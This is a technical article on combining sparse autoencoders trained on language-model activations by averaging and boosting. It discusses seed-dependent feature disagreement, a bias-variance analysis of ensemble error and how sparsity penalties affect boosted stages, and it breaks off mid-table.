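# Ensembling, Bagging and Boosting of Sparse Autoencoders for Stable Features

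## Sparse autoencoders and why repeated runs disagree

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can interpret. Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things, so knowing which neurons fired explains little. An SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Ideally each direction stands for one concept, and some come close. One may fire on percent signs after numbers, another on adverbs such as "often". Researchers use these directions to detect concepts in text or to steer what a model writes.

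An SAE's training starts from random weights, which affect the directions it learns. Two SAEs trained on the same data in the same order can therefore learn sets of directions that only partly overlap. Statisticians have long handled unstable models by training several and combining them. This is called ensembling, and several groups have now tried it on SAEs.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Take the activation vector $a$ that a language model computes at one token (a word or piece of a word), and let $d$ be its length. The SAE has $m$ latents, where $m$ is larger than $d$, often many times larger. An encoder turns $a$ into $m$ coefficients, one per latent, and a decoder turns the coefficients back into a vector $\hat a$ that should resemble $a$. In the form that Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, give it:

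$$c = h(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat a = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i f_i + b_{dec}$$

The function $h$ sets most coefficients to zero, and a latent fires, or is active, when its coefficient is above zero. The vector $f_i$ is column $i$ of the decoder matrix, the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction. Interpretability researchers call this vector a feature, and the $m$ features make up the dictionary. The word "feature" is a slight overstatement, since training does not guarantee that the language model itself uses $f_i$ as a unit.

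Training adjusts the weights to minimise the following quantity, averaged over the training activations:

$$\|a - \hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda \|c\|_p$$

The squared distance measures the reconstruction error. The penalty on the coefficients, weighted by a $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses, favours solutions in which few latents fire. Sparsity is needed because an SAE with more latents than input dimensions, and no limit on how many may fire, could copy its input perfectly while its features would mean nothing.

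Three versions of $h$ are the most common. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and uses an L1 penalty (the sum of the coefficients) to push weak coefficients to zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and zeroes the others, which makes the penalty unnecessary. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and keeps only the values above it, unchanged.

L0 and explained variance measure how well an SAE does its job. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, and explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. For each coordinate, Gadgil and colleagues divide the summed squared error by the summed squared deviation from the mean and subtract the ratio from 1. They then average the results over the $d$ coordinates. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always returns the mean scores 0.

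Explained variance trades off against sparsity. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) raised a TopK SAE's explained variance on GPT-2, a small older language model, from 0.862 to 0.902 by letting it use 80 latents per token instead of 32. The activation function $h$ also matters. A ReLU SAE with 62 active latents reached 0.833, while a TopK SAE with 64 reached 0.892.

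### The seed experiment

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) prompted most of the work on combining SAEs. Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and saw the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, a large text collection, in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights.

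Comparing two such SAEs requires matching their latents, which have no natural order. Latent 5 in one run need not correspond to latent 5 in the other, even if both runs found exactly the same features. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs every latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other to maximize the pairs' total cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Paulo and Belrose ran the pairing twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

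By that rule the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the share was 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine. About 35% of the latents in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This percentage falls more slowly as runs are added, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero, which would mean that some latents have no counterpart however many runs one adds. However, nine runs are limited evidence for that extrapolation.

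The overlap also depends on the training setup. It shrank with more latents or with more of them allowed to fire at once, and grew with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs.

Many of the unmatched latents look sensible. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then scored the explanation by how well it predicted where the latent fires on new text. Chance is 0.5, and the average score was 0.72. One latent in the first run responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the second run, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to stray characters inside longer words, and its explanation scored 0.56. They picked this pair to show the contrast, and on average the features that recurred in more runs scored higher. Still,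 anyone who trained only the second SAE would have missed the court-citation feature.

### What counts as the same feature

A cosine similarity of 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, is a strict threshold in hundreds of dimensions because random directions there are nearly perpendicular. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) gives the expected absolute cosine of two random vectors in 512 dimensions as about 0.035. In a blog post about the seed experiment, EleutherAI justified the cut-off on practical grounds, since it excludes over 99% of the latents for which the encoder and decoder pairings disagree. The similarities also fell into a high cluster and a low one, with 0.7 as a workable border between them.

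The Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. At 131,000 latents, one comparison took EleutherAI eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory. A faster alternative matches each feature in one SAE to the feature in the other with the highest cosine similarity. Two features may then share a match, but in practice the choice of method hardly matters. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of common features barely changed, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods' sets of matched features had an intersection-over-union of 0.978. Most measures in work on combined SAEs therefore use best-match cosine, including the stability score of Gadgil and colleagues and the reappearance probability of Gerasimov and colleagues, which estimates how often a feature finds a match in a fresh run.

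Requiring the encoder to match too makes more difference. Jedryszek and Crook trained ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds. Fewer than 10% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, and fewer than 2% passed the strict test for both encoder and decoder. Both figures are far below the 42% on Pythia-160M, so no single percentage describes the overlap between SAEs.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, dispute this pessimistic reading. They report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This is the average cosine similarity over all matched pairs, so it cannot be compared with a 42% share of pairs that pass a threshold. They also tried a range of training settings and kept, for each type of SAE, the configuration that scored highest on this measure, so the 0.80 is best read as what careful tuning can reach. It does show that disagreement on the scale of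 the Llama result is not inevitable.

The two groups also rank TopK and ReLU SAEs differently on consistency. Song and colleagues got their highest consistency from TopK, and their ReLU SAEs scored lower because many latents rarely fired. Gerasimov and colleagues, working on GPT-2, found that under 1% of ReLU features almost never recurred across runs, compared with roughly 10% of TopK features at a similar L0. Nobody seems to have reconciled these results.

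Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether SAEs learn the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed, and compared each SAE with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 29% of its features passed the strict test against it. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was still close, but only 2% of features matched.

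### Missing features or a different description

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the non-convex loss function, which has many local minima. The starting point affects which one training reaches. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, they add that TopK is discontinuous, which may make the problem worse. This explains why the runs end in different places, but not what the difference between them means. There are two accounts of that.

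One possible explanation is that every dictionary is incomplete, because the activations contain more features than one SAE has room for, and each run learns a different selection. Leask and Bussmann (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, support the premise with a technique they call stitching, in which they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these latents improved the smaller SAE's performance, so it must have lacked what they capture. However, they compared SAEs of different sizes, not different seeds. Song and colleagues tested the effect of having too few latents directly, using synthetic data where they knew the true features. With 80 latents for 800 true features, the learned features matched true ones with an average cosine of 0.75, and two runs matched each other at only 0.60.

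The rival account holds that the dictionaries describe the same region of activation space in different but equally good ways. For a two-dimensional example, suppose one SAE has the directions east (1, 0) and north (0, 1), and another has east and a slanted direction (0.8, 0.6). The point (2, 1) equals 2 × east + 1 × north, and also about 0.67 × east + 1.67 × slanted. Both SAEs reconstruct it exactly with two active latents, as they do every point between east and the slanted direction. Yet north has a cosine of only 0.6 with its nearest counterpart, so it counts as missing from the second run under the 0.7 rule. An L1 penalty would favor the slanted version, whose coefficients sum to 2.33 rather than 3. Training a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ would favor neither, which may be part of why TopK runs differ more from one another in some experiments.

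Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, also prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents, even with every feature held fixed. The proof shows only that such dictionaries exist, and trained SAEs need not be this ambiguous. Runs may also disagree about concepts that vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that an SAE can represent such a concept either with a compact group of features that spans the whole curve or with many features that each cover a short stretch of it. There is no obvious reason for two runs to divide the curve at the same places. In the synthetic tests of Song and colleagues, surplus capacity made runs disagree, as predicted. With 160 latents for 80 true features, each SAE matched the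 true features at 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. On real activations, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that fail to recur still occupy much the same subspace from run to run.

The accounts imply different ways to combine runs. If dictionaries are incomplete, the unmatched features are the valuable ones, and pooling several runs should cover more of what the network represents. If the dictionaries are alternative descriptions, pooling mostly adds redundant versions of features one run already had, so it makes more sense to keep the features that recur or to compare whole subspaces.

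A single SAE can have too many latents for some concepts and too few for others. When Song and colleagues made some synthetic concepts common and others rare, as in natural language, the common ones got more than their share of latents and the rare ones got too few. On Pythia-160M, the most frequent features matched across runs at 0.964 on average and the rarest at 0.514. This fits a shortage of latents for rare concepts somewhat better than a surplus for common ones, but a rare feature can be ambiguous as well as missing.

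### Bagging and boosting

Ensemble methods grew up in supervised learning, where every training example carries a correct answer. Suppose the task is to predict house prices. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, draws several training sets from the original one with replacement (each draw is a bootstrap), trains a model on each, and averages the predictions. If a house is worth 300 thousand and three models predict 270, 320 and 325, the average is 305. The individual errors were 30, 20 and 25, and the average is off by 5, because errors in opposite directions cancel. What bagging reduces is variance, the part of the error that comes from the accident of which examples a model saw. With $J$ models whose errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlate pairwise at $\rho$, the error of the average has variance

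$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$$

More models shrink the second term only. If the models all make the same mistakes, $\rho$ is 1 and averaging gains nothing.

Boosting trains models one after another and adds their outputs. Suppose the first model predicts 250 for every house. A house worth 300 then has a residual of +50, and one worth 200 has a residual of −50. The second model trains on these residuals instead of the prices, and might use floor area to predict +40 and −40. The sums are 290 and 210, and a third model can train on the remaining residuals of +10 and −10. Each step reduces bias, the systematic error of a model too simple for its task. Averaging equally simple models would not remove this error.

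An SAE has no labels and is trained to reconstruct its input, so bagging can average the reconstructions of several SAEs and boosting can add them up. But hardly anyone trains an SAE for its reconstructions, since the exact activations are already available. Users want the features, and these are harder to combine because latent 512 in one SAE has no relation to latent 512 in another. Gadgil and colleagues point out that ensembling without labels has mostly been used for clustering and anomaly detection. Clustering has the same matching problem, because cluster numbers are arbitrary from one run to the next. An ensemble of SAEs can therefore lower the reconstruction error and still give users a longer list of features, many of them near-duplicates, with no indication of which ones to trust.

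## Averaging SAEs trained from different random starts

The simplest way to combine SAEs is to train several that differ only in their initial weights, pass an activation through each one, and average their reconstructions. This avoids the matching problem because the averaging happens in activation space, where the coordinates mean the same thing for every SAE. Gadgil and colleagues call this naive bagging. It is naive in that all the SAEs train on the same data instead of on bootstrap samples.

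Write $g_j(a)$ for the reconstruction that SAE $j$ produces from the activation $a$. With $J$ SAEs, the ensemble's output is

$$g_{NB}(a) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} g_j(a)$$

### The dictionary behind an average

It isn't obvious that an average of outputs has any features. Gadgil and colleagues prove that it does (Proposition 3.1), and the proof only rearranges a sum. Each $g_j(a)$ is a sum of features times coefficients, plus a bias, so

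$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i^{(j)} f_i^{(j)} + b_{dec}^{(j)}\right) = \sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{c_i^{(j)}}{J}\, f_i^{(j)} + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} b_{dec}^{(j)}$$

The right-hand side has the form of an SAE reconstruction. Its dictionary concatenates the members' dictionaries, giving $mJ$ features, each unchanged. Each coefficient is divided by $J$, and the new bias is the average of the old ones. The feature vectors could be divided by $J$ instead, but Gadgil and colleagues divide the coefficients because researchers usually fix features at length 1 so that they represent only directions. The same rearrangement works for any weights in place of $1/J$, so it also covers boosting, where every weight is 1.

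For example, two SAEs with zero bias can reconstruct the activation (2, 1) differently. SAE A has the features east (1, 0) and north (0, 1), with coefficients 1.8 and 0.8, so its output is (1.8, 0.8). SAE B has the features east and (0.8, 0.6), with coefficients 0.7 and 2.0, so its output is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 2.0 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.3, 1.2). The average of the two outputs is (2.05, 1.0).

Concatenating the two dictionaries gives the directions east, north, east and slanted, with halved coefficients 0.9, 0.4, 0.35 and 1.0. The decoded output is 0.9 + 0.35 + 0.8 = 2.05 in the first coordinate and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 in the second, the same point as the average of the two SAEs' outputs. The squared error is 0.08 for A, 0.13 for B and only 0.0025 for the average, because A's output was too small and B's was too large.

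The example also shows the method's two main drawbacks. First, East appears twice in the dictionary, with no indication that the two entries are the same feature. Gadgil and colleagues say they also tried boosting because of this redundancy. Second, four latents fire where each SAE used two. Halving a coefficient leaves it nonzero, so the ensemble's L0 is the sum of its members' L0 values. Eight SAEs with 128 active latents each make an ensemble with 1,024.

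An L1 penalty does not detect this, because the four stacked coefficients add up to 2.65, midway between A's 2.6 and B's 2.7. Dividing a ReLU SAE's encoder weights by $J$ divides its coefficients by $J$, so an ensemble of ReLU SAEs is an ordinary ReLU SAE with $mJ$ latents. Its L1 penalty equals the members' average and its reconstruction error is no higher than their average, so its training loss is at least as good as that of a typical member. Training one SAE of that size directly could in principle reach the same loss or a lower one. A TopK ensemble differs slightly from a large TopK SAE, because it reserves $k$ places for each member, while the large SAE would let all its latents compete for all $kJ$ places.

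Dividing by $J$ also weakens the features that pooling should be best at collecting, those that only some runs learn. Suppose the court-citation feature from the seed experiment should have a coefficient of 4 on some token, but only two of eight SAEs have learned it and the other six leave its direction out. The averaged output then has 2 × 4/8 = 1 along that direction, which is 3 too low, for a squared error of 9. Six of the single SAEs have a squared error of 16 there and two have none, for an average of 12. Averaging helps a little, but either SAE that learned the feature does much better alone. Adding more SAEs would not change this if one run in four learns the feature. Averaging only weakens the feature in the reconstruction, though. The latent still fires on the same tokens, so it can still be used to detect court citations.

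### Bias, variance and the number of SAEs

The argument for averaging runs as follows. Fix the training set and one activation $a$. Let $\bar g$ be the average reconstruction of $a$ over all the SAEs that training could produce from different initial weights, and write the output of SAE $j$ as $\bar g + \delta_j$, where $\delta_j$ is that run's deviation. The deviations average to zero by definition. The error of the ensemble is then

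$$a - g_{NB}(a) = (a - \bar g) - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\delta_j$$

Squaring this and taking the expectation gives three terms. The squared length of $a - \bar g$ is a fixed number, the bias, since it does not depend on the seeds. The cross term vanishes, because it multiplies a fixed vector by deviations that average to zero. What remains is the squared length of the averaged deviations, which expands into $J^2$ products $\delta_i \cdot \delta_j$, each divided by $J^2$. When $i$ and $j$ differ, the runs are independent and the product averages to zero. Only the $J$ products of a deviation with itself are left, and each averages to the variance $V$ of a single run. So

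$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a - g_{NB}(a)\|^2 = \underbrace{\|a-\bar g\|^2}_{B} + \frac{V}{J}$$

This is Proposition A.2 of Gadgil and colleagues. In the general formula for bagging, correlated errors leave a remainder of $\rho\sigma^2$ however many models one adds. This remainder corresponds to $B$ here. Averaged over many activations, the two formulas are the same if $\sigma^2 = B + V$ and $\rho = B/(B+V)$, the share of a single SAE's error that all runs have in common.

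The runs are independent only because the training set is fixed, as Gadgil and colleagues point out in a remark on the proof. If the choice of training text is also treated as random, the errors of the eight SAEs are no longer independent, because all eight were trained on the same text. An error that comes from the particular 800 million tokens is therefore part of $B$, and training with new seeds cannot reduce it.

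Naive bagging partly guarantees a lower reconstruction error. For any set of vectors, the squared distance from $a$ to their mean is never larger than the mean of their squared distances to $a$. The ensemble's squared error on any activation therefore can't exceed the average of its members' errors, even if their features are useless. Gadgil and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 preprint that theory relating reconstruction to the identifiability of interpretable features would help downstream users more.

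### How much of the error comes from the seed

Gadgil and colleagues tried the method on three language models, each with its own type of SAE. GELU-1L has one layer and 3.1 million parameters, Pythia-160M has 12 layers, and Gemma 2-2B, by far the largest, has 26. They trained every SAE on the residual stream, the vector to which each layer adds its output, using 800 million tokens from a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts, and tested on another 7 million tokens. Each ensemble had eight SAEs. They repeated each experiment five times, with new initial weights each time for naive bagging.

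They chose the settings of the base SAE so that its explained variance came close to 0.90. That is a demanding target for SAEs of about 16,000 latents, and it made them rather dense:

| Language model | Activation length | SAE type | Latents per SAE | L0 of one SAE | L0 of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 512 | ReLU | 16,384 | about 380 | about 3,000 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | TopK | 16,128 | 128 | 1,024 |
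| Gemma 2-2B | 2,304 | JumpReLU | 16,128 | about 950 | about 7,600 |

The rounded L0 values are calculated from the relative sparsity in the 2025 preprint, which is L0 divided by the number of latents. Naive bagging multiplies both by eight, so the ratio stays the same (0.059 for Gemma) while the number of latents a person would have to read for each token grows eightfold. In all three ensembles, L0 exceeds the dimension of the activation. A basis of 768 directions can represent any 768-dimensional vector exactly, so a code that uses 1,024 latents is hard to call sparse.

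Averaging lowered the squared error on all three models. From the errors of one SAE and of eight one can solve for the two unknowns in the formula. The error of one is $B + V$, the error of eight is $B + V/8$, and so $V$ is 8/7 of the difference. Gadgil and colleagues do not give this split, which is a calculation from their published averages:

| Language model | Error, one SAE | Error, eight SAEs | Implied $V$ | $V$ as a share of one SAE's error | Implied floor $B$ |
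|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 41.7 | 35.1 | 7.5 | 18% | 34.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 33.0 | 24.7 | 9.4 | 29% | 23.5 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 716.7 | 234.1 | 551.5 | 77% | 165.2 |

Only the shares can be compared across rows, because the models' activations, and therefore the errors, are on different scales. Given the confidence intervals for Gemma, its 77% could be about a point higher or lower.

The last column is the error that the ensemble would approach as seeds are added. With eight SAEs, GELU-1L is already within 3% of it and Pythia-160M within about 5%. This agrees with Gadgil and colleagues, who say they stopped at eight because most of their measures had begun to level off. Gemma's error should keep falling, to about 200 with sixteen SAEs and toward a floor of 165, but each doubling of the ensemble doubles the training compute. Eight SAEs raised Gemma's explained variance from 0.920 to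 0.974, and the same calculation puts the ceiling at about 0.982. For GELU-1L the ceiling is about 0.90, hardly above the 0.895 that eight SAEs reached. The formula can also be checked on smaller ensembles. Two SAEs on Gemma should have an error near 441 and four an error near 303, and values far from these would mean that one of the assumptions fails.

If every run either captures a feature fully or leaves it out, as in the court-citation example, $V$ is the part of the activation that one run misses and another captures, and $B$ is the part that both miss. A second SAE would then capture only 18% of what the first left out on GELU-1L, and 77% on Gemma. Real SAEs also make small coefficient errors that vary between runs. These errors add to $V$, so the percentages are better taken as upper limits on how much the runs complement one another.

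It is not clear why Gemma is so different, because the three experiments vary the language model, the layer and the SAE type together. The SAE type may explain some of the difference. An L1 penalty pulls every coefficient below its ideal value in every run, so the runs share this error and averaging cannot remove it. The SAEs on GELU-1L had such a penalty and show the smallest seed variance. JumpReLU avoids this shrinkage. This explanation is a guess, and checking it would require training two SAE types on one model.

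A small $V$ also does not mean that the runs agree about features. The east-and-north dictionary and the east-and-slanted one can reconstruct the same points exactly, so they have no variance, yet they do not match. On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose could match fewer than half of the features across seeds, while the runs of Gadgil and colleagues shared about 71% of their error. Although Paulo and Belrose used a different part of the model and a larger SAE, the two results suggest that different dictionaries can make similar errors.

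The high L0 limits how far these numbers generalize, since seeds disagree more when more latents can fire. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three sparsity levels. The share of features with a match in both other runs was 64% with 64 active latents, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. Most latents had stopped firing at 256, but even among those that still fired, only about 16% had a match in both other runs. SAEs sparser than those of Gadgil and colleagues might therefore have less seed variance for averaging to remove, though nobody seems to have measured this.

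Letting a single SAE use more latents per token also lowers the error, with a smaller increase in L0 than bagging. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active latents on GPT-2 from 32 to 80, the unexplained share of the variance fell by 29%. Naive bagging on Pythia-160M lowered it by 24% and needed eight times the L0. The comparison is loose, because the models differ and gains get harder as explained variance rises, but it gives little reason to average SAEs if the only goal is better reconstruction.

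### Bootstrapped training data

Gadgil and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out the bootstrap. They wanted every SAE to train on the same dataset, so that only the initial weights could explain differences between the SAEs. They also consider bootstrapping impractical for datasets of millions or billions of activations because of the memory and storage it needs.

A bootstrap needs a lot of storage only if one saves the activations first. For Gemma, 800 million vectors of 2,304 numbers at two bytes each come to about 3.7 terabytes. In a bootstrap sample as large as the dataset, the number of times each token appears follows very nearly a Poisson distribution with mean 1. A training script can therefore stream the text, draw a number from this distribution for each token, and use the token that many times. Statisticians have long used this method to bag models on streaming data. Ghosh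 and colleagues do something similar for SAEs. They generate activations from a stream of text, keep a random 1%, 5% or 10% of each batch for training, and discard the rest. Isolating the initial weights is therefore the better of the two reasons.

Whether a bootstrap would be worth doing depends on how much the resampled datasets would differ. Each would omit about 37% of the tokens, leaving some 506 million distinct tokens out of 800 million, but the mix of features would barely change. If a feature fires on $n$ tokens of the original data, its count in a bootstrap has a mean of $n$ and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt n$, a relative variation of $1/\sqrt n$. This is about 11% for a feature that fires 80 times, or once in ten million tokens, and about 0.1% for one that fires 800,000 times, or once in a thousand tokens. The average latent in the Pythia-160M SAEs fires more than six million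 times over the training data, so its count would vary by about 0.04%. An SAE with 16,000 latents probably wouldn't have one for a feature that fires only 80 times.

This arithmetic wrongly treats tokens as independent draws. A rare surname may occur 80 times in the data but in only four documents, 20 times in each. Because tokens in the same document depend on one another, a sensible bootstrap draws whole documents. The surname's count then varies by $1/\sqrt 4$, or 50%, and about one bootstrap in 50 contains none of the four documents. The counts of common features also vary more, but still only slightly. If a feature's 800,000 occurrences come from 2,000 long code files, its count varies by about 2% instead of 0.1%. A document-level bootstrap would mainly affect the rare features, on which seeds already agree least.

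Ghosh and colleagues found that even a random 1% of the activations had the same average length as the full stream, to within half a percent. When they instead selected the same number of activations that lay far apart from one another, the average length rose by 29%. SAEs trained on these selections reconstructed activations worse than SAEs trained on random subsets, but their latents got better scores for automatically written explanations in 79% of the comparisons. A biased selection like this would probably do more than a bootstrap to make resampled SAEs differ from one another, though their reconstruction would be somewhat worse.

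Ghosh and colleagues also prove conditions under which SAEs trained on a random subsample and on the full data should learn the same features. The two runs must share the same objective, both datasets must represent the same underlying distribution, training must come close to the best solution, and that solution must be unique up to the order of the latents. A bootstrap meets the first two conditions at this scale, but the seed experiments suggest that real SAEs fail at least one of the last two. If all four held, every run would converge on the same dictionary, so combining runs with different seeds or resampled data would add nothing.

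A bootstrap would also change the order of an SAE's training data, which may matter more than changing the frequencies. Lim and colleagues trained every run on the same activations in the same order. Their features had an average best-match cosine of 0.79 across seeds on Pythia-70M, and they suspect that the fixed order partly explains this similarity. They have not tried a different order. Shuffling the data separately for each SAE, without a bootstrap, might make an ensemble's members less alike. In the formula, this would move some of the error from $B$ to $V$, which averaging can reduce.

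The amount of data also has a large effect. Using SAEs with 64 active latents, Lim and colleagues counted a feature as stable if both other runs had a match for it and as unstable if neither did. Of the features in these two groups, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. For the ReLU SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that passed the strict test against the reference rose from 28% at 5 million tokens to 47% at 50 million. Two of the three matched pairs they print have the same latent number in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights, so differences in the data alone may account for most of the mismatch. However, the result does not carry over directly to bootstrapping, because their subsamples differ in size and a bootstrap keeps the size fixed.

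None of these studies trained SAEs on bootstraps, and no other SAE study appears to have done so. Gerasimov and colleagues list "bagging-style feature pooling" among the ways to make SAEs more stable, but they mean collecting features from SAEs trained with different seeds. So far, SAE ensembles of this kind average only over initial weights, and it is unknown how much of $B$ comes from the particular text in the training set.

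## Training each SAE on what the earlier ones missed

Averaging SAEs cannot reduce the error below $B$, the part that all runs share. Boosting targets this shared error by training each new SAE on the residual from the earlier ones. It concatenates the dictionaries as naive bagging does, but keeps the coefficients at full size because it adds the SAEs' outputs instead of averaging them.

### The algorithm

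Suppose SAEs 1 to $j-1$ are finished and SAE $j$ is next. For each training activation $a$, the algorithm of Gadgil and colleagues does the following:

1. It sets a running total $e$ to the zero vector.
2. It feeds $a - e$ to SAE 1 and adds the output to $e$, then does the same with SAE 2, and so on through SAE $j-1$.
3. It computes the residual $r = a - e$.
4. It feeds $r$ to SAE $j$, which returns coefficients $c$ and a reconstruction $\hat r$.
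5. It computes the loss $\|r - \hat r\|_2^2 + \lambda\|c\|_p$ and takes a gradient step on the weights of SAE $j$ only.

SAE $j$ starts from random weights, and the residual is both its input and its target. Only the first SAE receives the original activation, because step 2 has nothing to loop over when $j = 1$, so it is an ordinary base SAE. Later training doesn't change the finished SAEs, and $\lambda$ and $p$ stay the same at every stage.

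Because each SAE learned from the residuals of the ones before it, anyone who uses the ensemble must run the SAEs in the same order. Even checking whether a single latent in SAE 5 fires on a token requires running SAEs 1 to 4 first, since SAE 5's encoder was trained on the residual they leave. An ensemble of averaged ReLU SAEs is equivalent to one large ReLU SAE, but a boosted ensemble is not, because the input to each later encoder depends on which earlier latents fired.

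The residual after the last stage is the ensemble's reconstruction error, so whatever a new SAE removes from its input is also removed from the ensemble's error. An SAE whose latents never fire and whose bias is zero has a loss equal to the squared length of its input. If training comes close to the minimum loss, the new SAE must do at least as well, so the error on the training data should not rise from one stage to the next.

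### Three features and two places

Suppose the SAEs are TopK SAEs with $k = 2$, and an activation is a weighted sum of three features at right angles, each of length 1. The coefficients are 5 for legal text, 3 for abbreviation and 2 for state name, so the activation has a squared length of 25 + 9 + 4 = 38.

SAE 1 has only two places, so it uses them for legal text and abbreviation. Suppose its encoder is slightly off and gives them coefficients of 4.6 and 2.7. The residual is then 0.4 of legal text, 0.3 of abbreviation and the full 2 of state name, with a squared length of 0.16 + 0.09 + 4 = 4.25. If SAE 2 has learned a state-name feature, it codes that with a coefficient of 2. If it also has a copy of the legal-text feature, it can use its remaining place to add the missing 0.4, which reduces the squared error to 0.09.

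The ensemble has used four latents for three features, because two of the latents represent legal text. A TopK loss doesn't penalise such duplicates. Training favours the latents that remove the most squared error over the whole dataset. If the state name occurs on one token in 1,000, a latent for it removes an average of 4/1,000 = 0.004 per token. If SAE 1 falls 0.4 short on legal text on one token in 20, a copy of that feature removes 0.4²/20 = 0.008. Correcting a common feature can therefore remove more error than learning a rare one, so boosting reduces duplicates only to the extent that the earlier SAEs reconstruct their own features accurately.

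### What an L1 penalty leaves over

With an L1 penalty, every SAE falls short systematically. Consider a single feature of length 1 whose true coefficient is $s$. The SAE chooses the coefficient $c \ge 0$ that minimises

$$(s-c)^2 + \lambda c.$$

The minimum is at $c = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$ and $s = 5$, the SAE codes the feature as 4 and leaves a residual of 1.

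It would be natural to expect the next SAE to pick up this leftover. With the same penalty it does not. Its loss is

$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{2} - c\right)^2 + \lambda c = \frac{\lambda^2}{4} + c^2,$$

which is smallest at $c = 0$. The penalty for firing cancels the gain from a better reconstruction, and any positive coefficient makes the loss worse by $c^2$. The second SAE stays silent on the leftover, as does every SAE after it. Lowering $\lambda$ from stage to stage would recover more of the shortfall, but the later SAEs would do it by relearning features that the first already has. Keeping $\lambda$ fixed, as Gadgil and colleagues do, at least discourages those copies.

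The training loss of a JumpReLU SAE typically includes a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent, whatever its coefficient. Firing a latent then lowers the loss only if $s^2 > \lambda$, in which case the SAE reconstructs the feature in full. A feature too weak to meet this condition at stage 1 is still too weak at stage 2.

A later SAE can learn features that the first SAE had no latent for, if they are strong enough that coding them lowers the loss despite the sparsity penalty. Boosting is meant to find these features. Later SAEs can also correct coefficients that an earlier encoder got wrong by more than the penalty. Their biases are not penalized, so they can reconstruct the mean of the residual without adding to the penalty.

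The second SAE may also learn latents for combinations of features that the first SAE already found. Suppose four features at right angles are active together and $\lambda = 2$. The first SAE leaves 1 of each feature unreconstructed, and the four leftovers add up to a vector of length 2. A latent for any one of the features could not lower the loss, but a latent that points along the sum can fire with a coefficient of 1, for a loss of $(2-1)^2 + 2 = 3$ instead of 4. This latent would look narrow because it fires only where all four features occur together, yet it adds no information about the token beyond what the first SAE's latents provide.

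This effect may be substantial. The published sparsity coefficient for the GELU-1L SAEs is 0.75, so each active latent would fall short by 0.375. If the roughly 380 active latents were at right angles, their combined shortfall would have a squared length of about 53, more than the SAE's measured error of 41.7. The estimate is crude, because 380 learned directions in a 512-dimensional space overlap and the training code may scale the coefficient differently from the published formula. Still, shrinkage could plausibly account for much of the residual that the second SAE receives on GELU-1L.

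### Lower error, and broad or narrow features

In practice the later SAEs remove a lot of error. The last two columns of this table are calculations from the averages that Gadgil and colleagues published, and the rest are their measurements:

| Language model | Explained variance, base SAE | Explained variance, eight boosted SAEs | Error, base SAE | Error, eight boosted SAEs | Implied floor for averaging | Average cut in error per added SAE |
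|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.875 | 0.961 | 41.7 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 16% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.906 | 0.998 | 33.0 | 0.8 | 23.5 | 41% |
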